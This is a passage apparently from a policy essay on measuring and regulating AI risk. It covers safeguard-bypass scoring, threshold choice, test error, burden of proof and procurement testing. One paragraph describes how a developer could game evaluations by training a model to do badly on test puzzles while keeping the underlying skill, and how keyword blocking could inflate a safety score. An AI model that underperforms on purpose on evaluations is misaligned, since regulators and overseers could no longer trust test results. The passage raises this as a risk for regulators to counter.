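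The fix involved a tradeoff that the police chiefs would recognize. Anthropic's new classifier also has a threshold, and it blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company had already set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a slightly mistaken judgement would be less likely to let a dangerous one through. After the order, it accepted still more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous requests.

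### From a score to a threshold

Anthropic says governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores each technique on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it.

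Someone still has to choose a formula for combining the scores. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 5, and technique X scores 5, 5, 1 and 1 while technique Y scores 3 on everything. Adding the scores gives 12 for both. Multiplying them gives 25 for X and 81 for Y. If only the highest score counts, X ranks as worse. X is a powerful attack that few people could carry out, and Y is a moderate one that many more could. Measurement can improve the individual scores, but choosing the formula means deciding which of these dangers to deal with first.

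A usable threshold also has to specify the test conditions. If a model solves 45% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 60% with 10 million, a rule that applies "above 50%" is ambiguous unless it sets the token budget. Random error can also put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. If a model's true score is 52% and the standard error is 3 points, a single test will put it below 50% about a quarter of the time. A developer who could take the test four times and submit the lowest score would come in below 50% nearly 70% of the time.

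The people who choose a threshold often suffer only some of the harm if they get it wrong. Police chiefs lose leads if the threshold for a face match is too high, but other people are investigated if it is too low. OpenAI defines "Critical" for its own products. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" under the June executive order, and an agency that wants to prevent attacks may give little weight to product delays. A measurement institute can make these choices easier to challenge by publishing error rates at several thresholds, so that a legislature can see what it would gain and lose at each.

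Once a score has consequences, people work to change it, which can be useful. Grother and colleagues write that developers who take part in NIST's tests have mainly wanted to reduce false non-matches overall. NIST therefore planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates across groups. A developer can meet that target by training on more varied faces, which is what NIST wants.

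But a target can also reward changes that don't help anyone. A company that wants to stay below a threshold for hacking ability could train its model to do badly on the kinds of puzzle in the test while leaving the underlying skill intact. A company that wants a high safety score could block every request containing the word "exploit", which would do little to stop criminals and would frustrate many programmers. Regulators can make this harder by using held-out tests, combining several measures, or giving an official discretion to investigate a model that scores just under the threshold, although such discretion makes the rule less predictable for developers.

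### Who has to prove what

The evidence will often fall between clear danger and clear safety, and the burden of proof then decides the case. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and C the cost of holding back a safe one. Holding the model back has the lower expected cost if

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a dangerous release would do nine times as much damage as an unnecessary delay, a regulator should hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it would do 99 times as much, the threshold is 1%. Tests can help estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, but estimates of the damage from a release or a delay depend on predictions about attackers and customers, and on how much weight the regulator gives to each. Several of the views described earlier differ on whether to wait for more evidence, but a regulator that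 waits is choosing to accept the default in the meantime.

Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 30%. A law that lets the government block a model only after showing that it is probably dangerous would allow the release, while a law that requires the developer to show that the chance of danger is below 5% would prevent it. Two regulators could therefore accept the same test results and reach different decisions. In most countries, the manufacturer of a new medicine must show that it is safe and effective before selling it. For many ordinary products, regulators must show a hazard before ordering a recall.

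OpenAI accepted the burden of proof before it released Astra. The model's preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not "rule out" the Critical level, so it strengthened its safeguards and security as if the model had reached that level. This is a sensible way to treat an inconclusive test when the precaution is manageable. The same approach is harder to justify when the precaution is withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people can use.

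Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 order, arguing that if a narrow way past a model's safeguards were enough to justify a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new frontier models, because no company can make its safeguards perfect. Statistics support part of this argument. No finite number of trials without a failure can prove that the failure rate is zero, so a rule that demands such proof is in effect a ban. Requiring proof of harm before a regulator can act has the opposite problem, because the proof may come only after an attack.

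A regulator can avoid both by demanding evidence that a developer could produce. For instance, it could require that independent testers, given a stated amount of time and computing power, fail to find a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. The developer would know in advance what it had to show, and the regulator would know what remained unproved. Anthropic says it supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. It spends heavily on safeguards, so it may also expect to pass such a test more easily than some competitors.

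### Buying needs less proof than banning

Measurements too weak to justify a ban can still help a government that buys AI. On 18 March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on testing systems before agencies adopt them and tools for measuring performance afterwards. According to GSA, CAISI will also help choose benchmarks and conduct hands-on tests in real federal work, and the two will produce checklists for other agencies.

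A buyer mainly needs to know which product does the job better and whether it is good enough. Suppose an agency gives two AI assistants the same 200 documents to summarise, and A makes a serious mistake in 8 of them and B in 20. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 11, so the agency has good reason to choose A. It doesn't have to prove that B is dangerous, and B's developer can still sell to everyone else.

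The same test is poor evidence about rare failures. If neither assistant leaked confidential information from the 200 documents, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1.5%. An agency can manage some of that uncertainty through the contract by starting with documents that aren't sensitive, requiring the vendor to report incidents and keeping the right to cancel. If monitoring then reveals a problem, the agency can switch products, while a government that has allowed the release of an open-weight model can't recall it.

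This lower standard is reasonable as long as a bad choice mostly harms the buyer. If an agency's assistant writes poor summaries, the agency has to correct them itself. But when a police force buys face recognition, or a benefits office buys software to detect fraud, the people the system wrongly identifies had no part in the purchase. Before signing those contracts, an agency should have the kind of evidence that NPL produced, with error rates for each group at the setting that staff will use. The Police National Database has had face searches since about 2014, but police chiefs did not receive NPL's findings until 2024.
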